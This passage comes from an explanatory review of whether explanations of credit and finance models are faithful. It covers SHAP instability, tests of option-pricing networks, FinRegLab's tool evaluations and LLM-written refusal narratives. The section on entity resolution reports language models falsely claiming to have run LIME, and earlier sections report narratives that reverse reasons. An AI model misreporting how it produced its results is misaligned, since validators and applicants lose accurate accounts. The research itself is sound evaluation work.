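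A real difference between models may still affect only applications that few people would ever submit. Shapley values depend on the model's predictions for mixtures of the applicant and the reference profile, and some of these mixtures hardly ever occur in practice. Black and colleagues cite an extreme case in which two credit models make the same prediction for every person in the data, but one model's explanation is based on gender and the other's on income and tax payments. The two models can differ only on applications that are not in the data. Each explanation may accurately describe how its model treats such applications, but an applicant would naturally read it as describing how the lender treats people. *The Impact of Stochasticity* similarly cautions that low agreement between attributions is not conclusive evidence that two networks work by different mechanisms.

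Stability is a poor test of faithfulness. A lender that gave "recent late payments" as the reason for every refusal would have perfectly stable explanations, whatever its model did. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that a ranking of inputs across a whole model cannot be faithful, stable and complete if equally good models disagree about which inputs matter more. Suppose one model relies more on input $j$ and an equally good one relies more on input $k$. A faithful ranking must put $j$ first for one model and $k$ first for the other, but a stable ranking must be the same for both. A complete ranking must put one input above the other, so it cannot avoid the conflict by declaring a tie. The proof has been checked by computer.

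The theorem applies wherever two such models exist, and the likeliest place is among correlated inputs. Caraker and colleagues trace how this happens in boosted trees. The input that the first tree happens to use absorbs most of the information the two share, which leaves later trees little reason to use the other. In an idealised case the favoured input's importance exceeds the other's by a factor of

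$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

which is about 5 at a correlation of 0.9. A different seed can favour the other input. In a survey of 77 public datasets, they found unstable attributions in 68%.

Caraker and colleagues compare the ranking of two correlated inputs, such as income and the debt-to-income ratio, to a coin toss. That is accurate only if the inputs are interchangeable as predictors of the outcome. If one carries information that the other lacks, most good models will tend to favour it and the ranking will be more stable. They also show that averaging attributions over many models can restore stability if the lender accepts ties, but the result then describes the group of models rather than the one the lender used for its decision.

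On the evidence so far, the explanations in Brunet and colleagues' results were probably faithful, and the models really differed. A validator can check a particular case by running both models on the same altered applications and comparing the outputs. The results do count against inferring "your debts are what make you a risk" from "this model refused you because of your debts", as readers often do. When late payments are the main reason in an equally accurate model, the lender's data don't settle whether debts or late payments matter more.

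### Why this model?

A refused applicant might accept that debt was the true reason under network A, but still object to the lender's use of A after learning about network C. Black and colleagues call this a crisis in justifiability. Lenders have traditionally justified a model by its accuracy, assuming that one model is the most accurate. If several are equally accurate, the lender cannot use accuracy to justify choosing one over the others.

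An applicant could complain that an equally accurate model might have approved them, or might have refused them for a reason that was easier to fix, such as high card use instead of a short credit history. In either case, Black and colleagues think the applicant is entitled to ask why the lender used the less favourable model.

Differences between real credit scores suggest that the first complaint is realistic. Black and colleagues cite a study of 500,000 credit files in which 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points between the three US credit bureaus. The legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale took this as evidence of arbitrary assessment. Black and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the bureaus using different but equally accurate models, assuming that the bureaus have similar information and the same aim. If their information differs, that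 explains some of the gap.

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue that this kind of arbitrariness becomes a problem only when many lenders use the same system, so that one arbitrary refusal shuts a person out everywhere. On their view, variety among models protects applicants, because someone refused by one bank may be accepted by another. Black and colleagues recognise this benefit but reply that US credit law is meant to prevent careless decisions by each lender, whether or not the applicant has alternatives.

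A stronger objection is that the existence of a more favourable model proves very little. For any refused applicant, a programmer could add an exception to the lender's model that approves that one person and leaves its accuracy practically unchanged. Every refused applicant, including those very likely to default, could therefore complain that an equally accurate model would have approved them. Black and colleagues note that a favourable model always exists in theory but may not be one that a developer could reasonably have found. The complaint is more convincing when ordinary development would have produced the other model. Brunet and colleagues' experiments come close to measuring how often that happens, because all their models came from a normal search over settings and seeds. By that standard, a minority of applicants could complain about the decision, and many more could complain about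 the reasons given for it.

An accurate list of reasons would not answer either complaint, because it explains only why this model refused the applicant. Black and colleagues observe that US law generally requires no more than that from lenders. A lender has to justify its way of making decisions only when someone shows that it has a disproportionate effect on a protected group. Brunet and colleagues also point out that the reasons may be of little use to an applicant unless the lender says how long the model will stay in use. Someone who spends a year paying down debts because of network A may find that the bank has since retrained it and that it now gives most weight to late payments.

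Black and colleagues want lenders to write down what they require of a model besides accuracy, such as equal error rates across groups or reliance on factors applicants can change, and to justify each requirement. Several models will usually still qualify, and no requirement of this sort can be a reason to prefer one random seed over another. Black and colleagues accept that a lender may then choose at random if it does so deliberately and records why, but they object to lenders making the choice without realising it.

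## Do explanations find the right answer when it is known?

To judge whether an explanation of a refusal is right, a researcher needs to know which inputs the model relies on. For a large network, nobody knows this in advance.

Researchers have found partial ways around the problem. They can generate artificial data from a rule they chose, as Chen and colleagues did with their simulated drug response. They can train a network on a problem with known mathematics and compare the explanation with theory. They can also change the inputs that an explanation lists and check whether this changes the model's output more than changing other inputs does.

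With artificial data or a known theory, the researcher knows how the data arose but not what the network learned from them. If the explanation names the wrong input, it may be unfaithful, or the network may have learned to use that input. Changing the inputs tests the network directly, but it can only show that one list of inputs is better than another.

### An option-pricing model with known mathematics

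Brigo, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretability in deep learning for finance*, compared explanations with the theory of the Heston model, which banks often use to price options. The options in their study give the holder the right to buy an asset at a fixed price (the strike) on a fixed date (the maturity). An option's value depends on how much the asset's price is likely to fluctuate before that date. In the Heston model, the size of the fluctuations is itself random:

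$$dS_t=\sqrt{v_t}\,S_t\,dW_{1t},\qquad dv_t=\kappa(\theta-v_t)\,dt+\sigma\sqrt{v_t}\,dW_{2t}$$

Here $S_t$ is the asset's price at time $t$, and $v_t$ is its variance, the square of its volatility. The terms $dW_{1t}$ and $dW_{2t}$ are random shocks with correlation $\rho$. The variance starts at $v_0$ and tends to return to a long-run level $\theta$ at speed $\kappa$. The parameter $\sigma$ determines how strongly the shocks move the variance.

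A trader can see option prices but has to work out the five parameters. Brigo and colleagues trained networks to do this in one step. They drew 10,000 sets of parameters at random and calculated the option prices for each set. The networks received these prices as implied volatilities (the volatility at which the standard Black–Scholes formula gives the option's price) for 11 strikes at each of 8 maturities, 88 inputs in all.

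One network was fully connected, meaning every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next. The other was convolutional, a design common in image recognition that passes small filters over a grid. The table compares the theory with the options that had the largest average Shapley values in each network.

| Parameter | Options that should matter in theory | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
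|---|---|---|---|
| Starting variance $v_0$ | Strikes near the current price, short maturities | Agrees | Right strikes, but some long maturities |
| Correlation $\rho$ | Strikes far from the current price, mainly short maturities | Agrees | Agrees |
| Volatility of the variance $\sigma$ | Strikes far from the current price, mainly short maturities | Agrees | Mostly strikes near the current price |
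| Long-run variance $\theta$ | Options that reflect long-term behaviour | Agrees | Agrees |
| Speed of return $\kappa$ | Options that show how the effect of the strike fades at longer maturities | Broadly agrees | Broadly agrees |

The convolutional network also estimated $v_0$ less accurately, with an average test error of 6.47% compared with 1.07% for the fully connected network. This suggests that its odd explanation correctly described a network that had learned the problem badly, which a method that always produced the textbook answer would have hidden.

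Brigo and colleagues also tried three methods that they call local: LIME, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). DeepLIFT compares the activity of each unit in the network with its activity for a reference input, and LRP traces the output back through the layers. LIME did worst. When its results were averaged over 1,500 test cases, the most influential options were scattered across the grid in no clear pattern. Its results could also change from one run to the next. Brigo and colleagues conclude that global methods, meaning Shapley values, agree with financial theory and that local methods generally do not.

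Their results support this for LIME but not clearly for DeepLIFT or LRP. DeepLIFT gave most weight to short maturities and extreme strikes for the fully connected network, and LRP did so for both networks. Theory links these options to $\rho$ and $\sigma$. Brigo and colleagues mostly applied the local methods to all five parameters together, so they could not check each parameter against theory as they did with Shapley values. The label "global" is also misleading, because each Shapley value explains a single output. The researchers obtained a global picture by averaging over test cases, as they did for LIME.

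The best result came from a fully connected network whose inputs Brigo and colleagues had "whitened" before training, which means mixing them to remove their correlations. Afzali, Della Corte and Papapantoleon (2026) prepared their inputs the same way in *Shapley-based Structural Analysis of Neural Calibration for Stochastic Volatility Models*, and warn that each whitened input combines several options. A map of Shapley values therefore shows broad patterns, but not the importance of particular options. The same problem presumably affects Brigo and colleagues' result.

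Afzali and colleagues found broadly similar patterns in different kinds of network, with short maturities and extreme strikes mattering most. They also chose about a third of the inputs using νSHAP, a variant of Shapley values that scores inputs by whether they are enough to preserve the output, and retrained a network on those alone. Its average error fell slightly, from 0.00046 to 0.00039. But they did not try a different third, so any third might have done as well.

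The νSHAP scores may also depend heavily on the small sample used to calculate them. A group of inputs counts as enough unless one of 100 comparison cases matches the explained case on those inputs and gets a clearly different output. To match, values must be within 0.05 of each other, on inputs whose standard deviation is about 1. If the inputs were independent and normally distributed, about 3 of the 100 cases would match on one input, and there would be only an 8% chance that any matched on two. Almost any pair of inputs would therefore count as enough because no comparison case matched on both. Afzali and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen. It may be one reason their νSHAP scores were spread more evenly than their SHAP values.

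### FinRegLab's tests on credit models

For *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Stanford professors Blattner and Spiess (2023) worked with FinRegLab, a US non-profit research organisation, to test explanation tools on credit data. They included tools from seven companies (Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI) and open-source versions of SHAP and LIME.

The researchers built four models using credit bureau records of more than 600,000 credit card applicants. A logistic regression and a small neural network each used 44 inputs. A larger neural network and a boosted-tree model (XGBoost) each used 652. The two complex models had AUCs of 0.86 and 0.87, compared with 0.80 and 0.82 for the simple ones. Some of the companies also supplied their own models, but none of the models came from a lender.

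To test the reasons given for refusals, Blattner and Spiess chose 3,000 applicants whose default probability was above 10% according to the XGBoost model, their cutoff for approval. Each tool had to list the four inputs that best explained each refusal. Five companies completed this task, and the open-source tools brought the total to nine entries.

Since nobody knew the right four inputs, the researchers used two substitute tests. In the nearest-neighbour test, they looked for another applicant with very similar values for the four listed inputs and checked whether the model would approve that person. If it would, an input missing from the list must have mattered. In the perturbation test, they changed the four listed inputs in the applicant's favour and measured how far the default probability fell. They compared both results with those for four randomly chosen inputs.

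The table gives average results for the two complex models. "Signed SHAP" means the four entries that listed the inputs with the largest positive SHAP values, the ones that most raised the applicant's estimated risk.

| | Signed SHAP | LIME | Random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar applicants whom the model would approve (lower is better) | 4% | 28% | 33% |
| Change in default probability after improving the four inputs | −4 points | +1 point | 0 points |
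| Refused applicants who would then be approved (higher is better) | 13% | 3% | 2% |

The signed SHAP entries clearly did better than chance, while LIME did only slightly better than chance on neighbours and sometimes moved the probability the wrong way. Random inputs are easy to beat in a model with 652 inputs, many of which hardly matter, so Blattner and Spiess also replaced each listed input with the one most closely correlated with it. For every tool and both models, changing the inputs on the signed SHAP lists reduced the default probability more than changing these substitutes did. LIME's lists did better than the substitutes in 56% of comparisons.

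Each test covers a weakness in the other. A list could pass the nearest-neighbour test by giving inputs that the model ignores but that usually accompany the ones it uses. That list would fail the perturbation test, because changing those inputs would have no effect on the model's output. However, the perturbation test can create applicants who would never exist, and it may favour SHAP because it resembles the calculation behind it. The nearest-neighbour test uses only real applicants. The signed SHAP tools did well on both tests.

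Blattner and Spiess show that, for models fitted to real credit data, some SHAP tools can pick out inputs connected with a refusal far better than chance. This is the strongest evidence that post-hoc explanations can be good enough for some tasks, since it comes from real credit records, models with hundreds of inputs and tools that companies sell to lenders. It is consistent with the impossibility theorems, which show that SHAP can mislead a user about some possible model.

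A lender still has to use the tool correctly. Two SHAP entries ranked inputs by the size of their values and ignored the sign, so their lists can include inputs that counted in the applicant's favour, which cannot be reasons for refusal. One of these entries had 24% of similar applicants approved. Two of the three LIME entries also ignored the sign, so some of LIME's poor results may come from how people used it.

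LIME did much better on the logistic regression. Improving the inputs it listed reduced the default probability by 12 points on average, compared with 7 for signed SHAP, perhaps because LIME's straight-line approximation suits such a simple model. But the best method also depended on the test. Signed SHAP was still better on the nearest-neighbour test, where the model would approve 9% of similar applicants, compared with 18% for LIME.

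Even good lists explained only a small part of the complex models' behaviour. A fall of 4 points is modest, and most refused applicants would still have been refused after the changes. Some started far above the limit, and four inputs out of 652 can have only limited influence. Blattner and Spiess add that their tests can show that the listed inputs matter more than others, but not that they are the four most important.

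### Where the tools disagreed or fell short

Tools that passed the tests could still give the same applicant different reasons. On average, two signed SHAP tools shared 2.4 of their four inputs for the logistic regression and 1.8 for the complex models. Two LIME tools shared 1.1 for the logistic regression and 0.3 for the complex models.

Blattner and Spiess attribute most of the disagreement between reliable tools to closely related inputs, such as mortgage payments 30, 60 and 90 days late. They tested this by grouping inputs and counting how many groups two lists shared. The next table shows the results for signed SHAP on the complex models.

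| How they grouped the inputs | Number of groups | Average agreement, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| No grouping | – | 1.8 |
| By loan type and kind of information | 56 | 2.1 |
| By kind of information, such as loan balance or severe delinquency | 14 | 2.3 |
| By loan type, such as mortgage or credit card | 4 | 3.1 |

Only grouping by loan type removed more than half of the disagreement. That grouping has only four groups, so two lists can easily agree by chance, and an applicant would learn little from a reason such as "credit card". Related inputs therefore explain some of the disagreement, but most of it remained with the more informative groupings.

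The same tool also gave different reasons for different models. Signed SHAP lists for the XGBoost model and the larger neural network shared only 30% of their inputs, the highest overlap for any pair of models. Since these lists had passed the fidelity tests for both models, the low overlap supports the earlier conclusion that accurate models often rely on different inputs.

In a separate task, Blattner and Spiess asked the companies to find realistic changes that would get each refused applicant approved within a year, ideally no more than four per applicant. One company searched for approved applicants whose finances the refused person could most easily match. Others combined high SHAP values with trial and error, or used automated searches. For the complex models, the suggested changes were often not enough for approval unless the researchers allowed many changes or unrealistically large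 ones. So a tool can correctly identify the inputs behind a refusal but fail to find practical changes that would lead to approval.

The researchers found a similar gap when they looked at differences between racial and ethnic groups. Some tools identified inputs behind much of the difference in the models' predictions. But removing a few of these inputs from a model made it less accurate and hardly reduced the difference. Automated searches through many alternative models produced better combinations of accuracy and fairness, because they could adjust many inputs at once.

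FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), a summary of the project, reports that no single tool was best at every task. It also notes that current tools cannot directly identify interactions between inputs, such as when late mortgage payments are a much stronger warning sign if the mortgage is large.

The evaluation could not test how well the tools' lists translate into the standard reasons that lenders put in notices to applicants, because the credit bureau required the researchers to hide the names of some inputs from the companies. The models had also gone through less testing and revision than a lender's own models usually do.

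### When a close match predicts badly

FinRegLab's tests concern what a model does. People also use simple surrogates to learn about the outcome that the model predicts, and for this a close match to the model can be misleading. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear surrogate to the network's predictions. The measure of fidelity was

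$$\lambda(f)=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-g(x))^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))}$$

where $f$ is the network and $g$ the surrogate. The score is 1 if the two always agree, and 0 if the surrogate does no better than always giving the network's average prediction. This is the usual statistic $R^2$, with the network's predictions in place of real outcomes. Eshbaugh also fitted an ordinary linear regression directly to the costs.

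| Model | $R^2$ against the network's predictions | $R^2$ against actual costs |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 1 | 0.87 |
| Linear regression fitted to the costs | – | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate fitted to the network | 0.9186 | 0.67 |

The surrogate matched the network closely but predicted costs less accurately than the network and even the ordinary regression. It fell short of the network because a linear surrogate leaves out the nonlinear patterns that can let a neural network outperform a linear regression. A bank that adopts a network for its extra accuracy could therefore end up with a surrogate that doesn't explain where that accuracy comes from.

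It is harder to see why the surrogate did so much worse than the ordinary regression, which is linear too. If least squares produces both linear models, and both are fitted and scored on the same data, then

$$R^2_{\text{surrogate}}=R^2_{\text{regression}}-\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(b(x)-g(x))^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}$$

where $b$ is the regression and $y$ the actual cost. The last term is also the amount by which a simple linear correction would improve the network's own $R^2$. Here it would have to be 0.11, so the correction would raise the network from 0.87 to 0.98. A properly trained network is unlikely to miss such an easy improvement. Part of the gap probably comes from the way Eshbaugh fitted the surrogate or split the data. The general point still holds, because $\lambda$ does not depend on actual costs and so cannot measure how well a surrogate predicts them. But the fall to 0.67 is a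 poor guide to how much accuracy other surrogates would lose.

In a second experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network to predict California house prices using homes in the middle 80% of the income range, then tested it on both that group and the top 10%. Fidelity was about 0.65 in both groups. The surrogate's typical error was 38% larger than the network's in the middle group but 9% smaller in the top group. A lender monitoring only fidelity would miss such a reversal when entering a new market.

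### Explaining the model and explaining the world

Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly accurate model does not necessarily show why the outcomes occur. A lender could have both and still not know why people default. Researchers test accuracy by comparing predictions with outcomes, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model, but neither comparison involves the process that produces the outcomes.

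One example is a group of networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays partly from the markers that show which side of the image is left or right. Images of infected and healthy people came from different sources, so the markers helped to predict the diagnosis. The explanations faithfully highlighted the markers, but a reader needed some medical knowledge to see that the markers had nothing to do with the disease. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

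Testing on new data exposed that error, but it cannot expose a misleading input that is correlated with the outcome in all the data. For example, people might default because they lose their jobs, while the lender has no record of job losses. If people who lose their jobs nearly always run up their credit cards, a network that relies on card use will predict well on all the lender's data. "High card use" will be a faithful explanation of the network's predictions, but lowering card limits might not prevent any defaults. To find this out, the lender would need cases with high card use or job loss but not both, which it could get, for instance, by varying card limits at random or obtaining employment records.

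Oh and Jin also consider a model that relies on no misleading input and is right in every possible case. It could still reach the right answers by different steps from those in the real process. A faithful explanation would describe the model's steps, but perfect predictions would not show whether the real process followed them.

The option-pricing studies have the same gap. Their networks learned from data that the researchers generated with the Heston model and its variants, and neither group tested its networks on market prices. An explanation that agrees with Heston theory therefore shows how the Heston models relate their parameters to option prices, but it gives no evidence that real markets work that way.

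A lender might try to close the gap by building economic knowledge into the model, much as Nair and colleagues did with their constraint on past-due accounts. Oh and Jin argue that such knowledge comes from the model's designers. If an explanation then shows that past-due accounts never lower the risk, it reflects the designers' assumption and is not new evidence about borrowers.

Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation can suggest a hypothesis about the world, provided that other evidence supports it, and that a model's record of good predictions can justify relying on its predictions. By that standard, a lender can use an accurate network to approve loans without knowing why people default. But the lender needs further evidence before telling borrowers that paying down their cards will make them less likely to default, or assuming that the same warning signs will work in a recession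 unlike any in its data.

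## Do explanations written by language models describe the decision?

Few borrowers who are refused a loan could understand a table of Shapley values. They need an explanation in sentences, which a language model (a neural network trained to produce text) can write cheaply for every application.

A lender can use a language model in two ways. The lender can have a separate credit model make the decision, compute attributions for that model, and use the language model only to put them into words. Or it can ask the language model itself to estimate the risk and give its own reasons, which researchers call a self-explanation. A validator can compare a narrated attribution with the original numbers, but a self-explanation has no such numbers to compare it with, so the validator has to test it against the language model's behaviour.

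### Where errors enter

| Step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Software computes attributions for the credit model | The reference profile may not suit the question, or one input may hide another |
| Software picks a few attributions for the language model | The text cannot cover what the software left out |
| The language model writes the narrative | It can name the wrong input, reverse a direction or misstate an amount |
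| A language model explains its own decision | It can repeat common beliefs about lending that played no part in its answer |

In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng built a narrating system and found losses at each step. Four boosted-tree models and a neural network score each loan application, and a smaller network combines their scores. The system reached an AUC of 0.954 on a public set of 32,581 applications.

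A past default ranked sixteenth of 17 inputs in the attributions. Pratama and Tseng think this is because another input, the loan grade, already reflects the borrower's credit history. A narrative that followed the attributions exactly would therefore leave out past defaults, even if they had lowered the grade and contributed to the refusal. The software then passed only the four largest attributions to the language model. On average, these made up 72% of the total size of an applicant's attributions, so the language model wrote its narrative without the other 28%.

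### One refusal, checked line by line

The language model was phi-2, a small model from Microsoft. Its prompt contained the default probability, a risk band, the applicant's data, and the four attributions with their directions and sizes. The prompt also listed the inputs that mattered most across all applicants.

Pratama and Tseng checked the narrative for one applicant, a 34-year-old renter with an income of $92,000 who wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The system estimated a 94% probability of default.

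| Input | Effect on risk according to the attributions | Effect on risk according to the narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | Raises it (+0.330, the largest) | Not mentioned |
| Renting | Raises it | Raises it |
| Venture purpose | Lowers it (−0.072) | Raises it |
| Income | Lowers it (−0.057) | Raises it |
| Age | Lowers it (−0.009) | Raises it |

Three of the four factors in the narrative had the wrong direction, and the narrative omitted the main factor, a loan as large as a year's income. The prompt gave the language model the right direction for income and the venture purpose, but no direction for age, which was not among the prompt's four attributions.

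Pratama and Tseng partly blame unstable attributions, because income raised the estimated risk for about half of the applicants they examined and lowered it for the rest. But the prompt stated the direction of income's effect for this applicant, so variation among other applicants cannot explain the reversal. Pratama and Tseng also suggest that the language model's general beliefs overrode the numbers. That could explain what the model said about the venture purpose, but a belief that high earners are safer would have led it to the right answer on income. The model may simply have presented everything it mentioned as a cause of the high risk.

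The prompt may have contributed to the failure. Pratama and Tseng describe it as instructing the model to translate the attributions without drawing its own inferences, but the template they print has no such instruction. It includes a question about how the case compares with typical patterns, which encourages the model to use general knowledge. The example is therefore weak evidence that strict prompting fails, and, as they acknowledge, it does not provide a failure rate.

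They recommend three automatic checks. The narrative must mention only inputs that were supplied, give each input the same direction as its attribution, and include the input with the largest attribution. This narrative failed all three. A lender could run the checks on every letter and send a fixed template instead whenever a letter failed any of them.

### How often narratives get the reasons wrong

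Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, measured error rates for five language models on four datasets. For one dataset, German Credit, they trained a random forest and selected 100 applicants it would refuse. Each language model received the applicant's data, averages for accepted applicants, and the three largest SHAP values. A sixth language model extracted the claims from each resulting narrative so that a program could compare them with the original values. The researchers checked 100 extractions by hand and found 94 completely correct.

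The table gives the results for German Credit in percent. "Values" are facts about the applicant, such as a loan term of 48 months.

| Language model | Values correct | Directions correct | Order correct | Main three inputs mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | 98.9 | 98.0 | 84.0 | 99.7 |
| gpt-4.1 | 100 | 92.7 | 93.0 | 100 |
| mistral-large-2512 | 90.0 | 81.0 | 72.3 | 98.3 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 96.1 | 60.5 | 74.0 | 94.7 |
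| ministral-14b | 91.7 | 67.8 | 70.3 | 91.0 |

At these rates, 100 letters with three reasons each would contain about six reversed reasons if written by claude-sonnet-4-6, 22 if written by gpt-4.1 and more than 100 if written by gpt-4o-mini. Models stronger than these five were available by the end of 2026 and may do better. But a lender that runs a small model on its own computers to protect customers' data would have an error rate at the worse end of the range.

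In 86% of the direction errors across the four datasets, the explanation presented something in the person's favour as a reason for the adverse decision, as phi-2 did with income. Van den Bulck and colleagues call the result a plausible falsehood. In German Credit, the random forest treated a "critical" credit history, having no checking account, and having no known savings as signs of lower risk, and gpt-4o-mini never described these correctly.

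If a critical credit history counted in a refused applicant's favour, a faithful letter would have to say so. A loan officer who compared this letter with one saying the history counted against the applicant would probably approve the false one, because it sounds right. Human review of the prose therefore tests plausibility, and may miss the errors that language models are most likely to make.

The errors can also be more common for some groups than others. In its German Credit narratives, gpt-4o-mini put the checking account first regardless of the SHAP values. The checking account was the true main reason for 57% of the men but only 38% of the women, so gpt-4o-mini identified the main reason correctly for 90% of men and 65% of women. Leaving sex out of the prompt would not correct an error that comes from the applicant's other data. The faithfulness of claude-sonnet-4-6 and gpt-4.1 did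 not differ significantly between groups.

Software can correct many of these errors before a letter goes out. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system in which one language model writes the narrative and another extracts from it the order, direction and value of each input. The system compares these with the SHAP table and returns any corrections to the first model, which writes another draft. Fixed rules can produce the corrections, so that step does not need a language model.

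Such a system makes the text match the attributions, but the attributions may still not answer the applicant's question. Even a true reason can be poor guidance. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, asked 20 language models to explain refusals made under explicit rules, including those for US public housing. One family had assets above the limit and owned a suitable home, either of which was enough for a refusal. The language model mentioned only the assets. If the family brought its assets under the limit and reapplied, it would still be refused because of the home, much like the applicant who pays down the cards under model C.

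Arunkumar V focused on refusals with several reasons. Among the explanations that gave at least one reason in full, 37% named nothing the person could change to get approved. Checking whether the reasons were correct could not distinguish these explanations from useful ones, but a strong language model could when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. The strongest models gave usable explanations for 92% to 99% of such refusals. These systems have exact rules, so the right answer can be computed. With a neural network that makes credit decisions, the lender would have to run the changed application through the model to see whether it would be approved.

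### When the language model explains its own decision

In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) gave three small open language models the details of LendingClub loans and asked for the probability of full repayment, without training them on past loans. The models' AUCs were 0.61, 0.65 and 0.67, compared with 0.73 for an ordinary boosted-tree model.

The researchers then computed SHAP values for the language models, which took about 440 runs per loan, or about 110,000 runs per model for 250 loans. They also asked each model whether inputs such as the debt-to-income ratio affect an application positively, negatively or not at all. All three models answered that a high ratio counts against the borrower. But according to the SHAP values, high ratios raised Gemma-2-9B's estimate of the chance of repayment.

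AlMarri and colleagues take this as a warning about self-explanations, but the test is indirect. They asked about each input in a separate prompt that described no applicant, so a model could answer from general knowledge of lending without describing any decision it had made. The SHAP values were also rough, since the researchers used only five reference points and four random orders of inputs for each loan. The detailed comparison covers just two inputs, and for one of them, the loan's sub-grade, the models' answers agreed with their SHAP values.

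Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested self-explanations without relying on attributions. If an explanation is faithful, someone who reads it should be better at predicting what the model will do in a similar case. They gave 18 language models cases from seven datasets, including predictions of people's incomes and responses to a bank's marketing campaign. Five other language models then predicted each model's answer to a second, real case that differed in at most two respects, once with the explanation and once without it. The score is

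$$\mathrm{NSG}=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}$ is the share of correct predictions. If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, it removes 6 of the 20 points of error and scores 0.3.

The explanations helped for all 18 models, with scores from 0.11 to 0.37. They also helped more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones, that had given the same answer. This suggests that a model's self-explanation contains some information about its own decision that another model could not supply from general knowledge. Mayne and colleagues also found that, 5% to 15% of the time, all five predictors were wrong after seeing the explanation. In the income task, such failures were more likely when the two cases differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex, race or age.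 The models therefore seemed to have trouble describing how they used the most relevant inputs, and there was little sign that their explanations concealed social bias.

An explanation that improves predictions on average can still be wrong about a specific change. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) tested this outside finance in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* They asked three language models to decide whether two records, such as two product listings, described the same thing, and then to propose a change that would reverse the answer. The researchers made the change and asked again. When the models changed whole fields of a record, the answer reversed 63% to 81% of the time. The range was 82% to 100% for post-hoc methods and for a hybrid that uses the model's self-explanation to choose which fields to test first.

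Much of this gap arises because the post-hoc methods keep changing a record and querying the model until the answer reverses, while a self-explanation is a single guess. A lender can check a proposed change by running it through the model before putting it in a letter. The hybrid did nearly as well as the full search while processing between a hundredth and a tenth as much text.

Teofili and colleagues also asked the models how they had calculated each field's importance score. ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME and gave its formula, but in several answers it said that the numbers were placeholders or came from a rule of thumb. Claude-4.6-Sonnet described a rule of thumb and said it had not run the full method. LLaMA-3.1-8B gave a different procedure from one record to the next. A validator should therefore disregard a language model's description of its own method unless there is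 a record of the calculation.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models are better at proposing changes that reverse their own decisions. It also found that a prompt built around a rationale made the proposed changes smaller and closer to the evidence people would choose, but less faithful. A lender that adjusts its prompts until the reasons look sensible could therefore be making those reasons less faithful.

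### Does looking inside the network help?

All these tests compare an explanation with a model's outputs. Mechanistic interpretability instead tries to find the steps a network carries out internally and the units that carry them out. In principle, it could replace the explanation a model generates about itself with direct evidence. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether this evidence leads to a single explanation. They borrowed the term "identifiable" from statistics, where it describes a quantity for which the data allow only one value.

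The experiments began with a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output, and it had learned XOR, a rule that gives 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. A network could compute this rule as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Both methods produce the same outputs through different intermediate steps.

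Researchers usually look for such steps in one of two ways. The first is to find a circuit, a part of the network that gives the same outputs as the whole when run alone, and then work out what its units do. Researchers again measure success by fidelity, with the circuit as the surrogate. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits with perfect fidelity. They could interpret the units of each circuit as logical steps in about 536 ways on average, which makes 45,543 explanations in all.

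The other way is to start with a possible algorithm and look for units that behave like its intermediate steps. The researcher changes an intermediate value in the algorithm, makes the corresponding change inside the network, and checks whether the two outputs still agree. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for XOR. Both passed this test perfectly, and together they matched the network in 159 different places.

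The problem grew with network size. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations found through circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several rules at once reduced the number, but no network in the size experiment had only one explanation.

These counts overstate the disagreement that a bank would notice. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations. All the explanations also give the same outputs for the inputs tested, so an applicant would get the same decision under any of them. The differences matter more to an engineer who wants to alter the network. If the engineer removes the units that one explanation links to an unwanted input, other units may still carry the same information.

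Conflicting explanations also arise without an exhaustive search. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, point to two research groups that studied the same model on the same task and published mechanisms that cannot both be right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose choosing between such explanations by qualities that scientists value in theories, such as simplicity and success in predicting new observations. New observations can decide between two explanations if they predict different results. Simplicity may not be enough to decide, since Méloux and colleagues found that it could not single out one explanation even in their small networks.

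Language models are much larger than these networks and learn far more varied tasks, so we can infer little from the counts about how many explanations a bank's model would have. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear at that scale, but they think anyone who relies on this should show why. They also suggest that a unique explanation may be unnecessary if people can use an explanation to predict and control the behaviour that matters. For example, a validator who suspects that a lending model uses applicants' postcodes could disable the units thought to carry that information, then check whether changing the postcode still changes the decision. The result would be useful even if several other explanations fitted the network equally well.

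## What must the reasons given to a refused applicant be true of?

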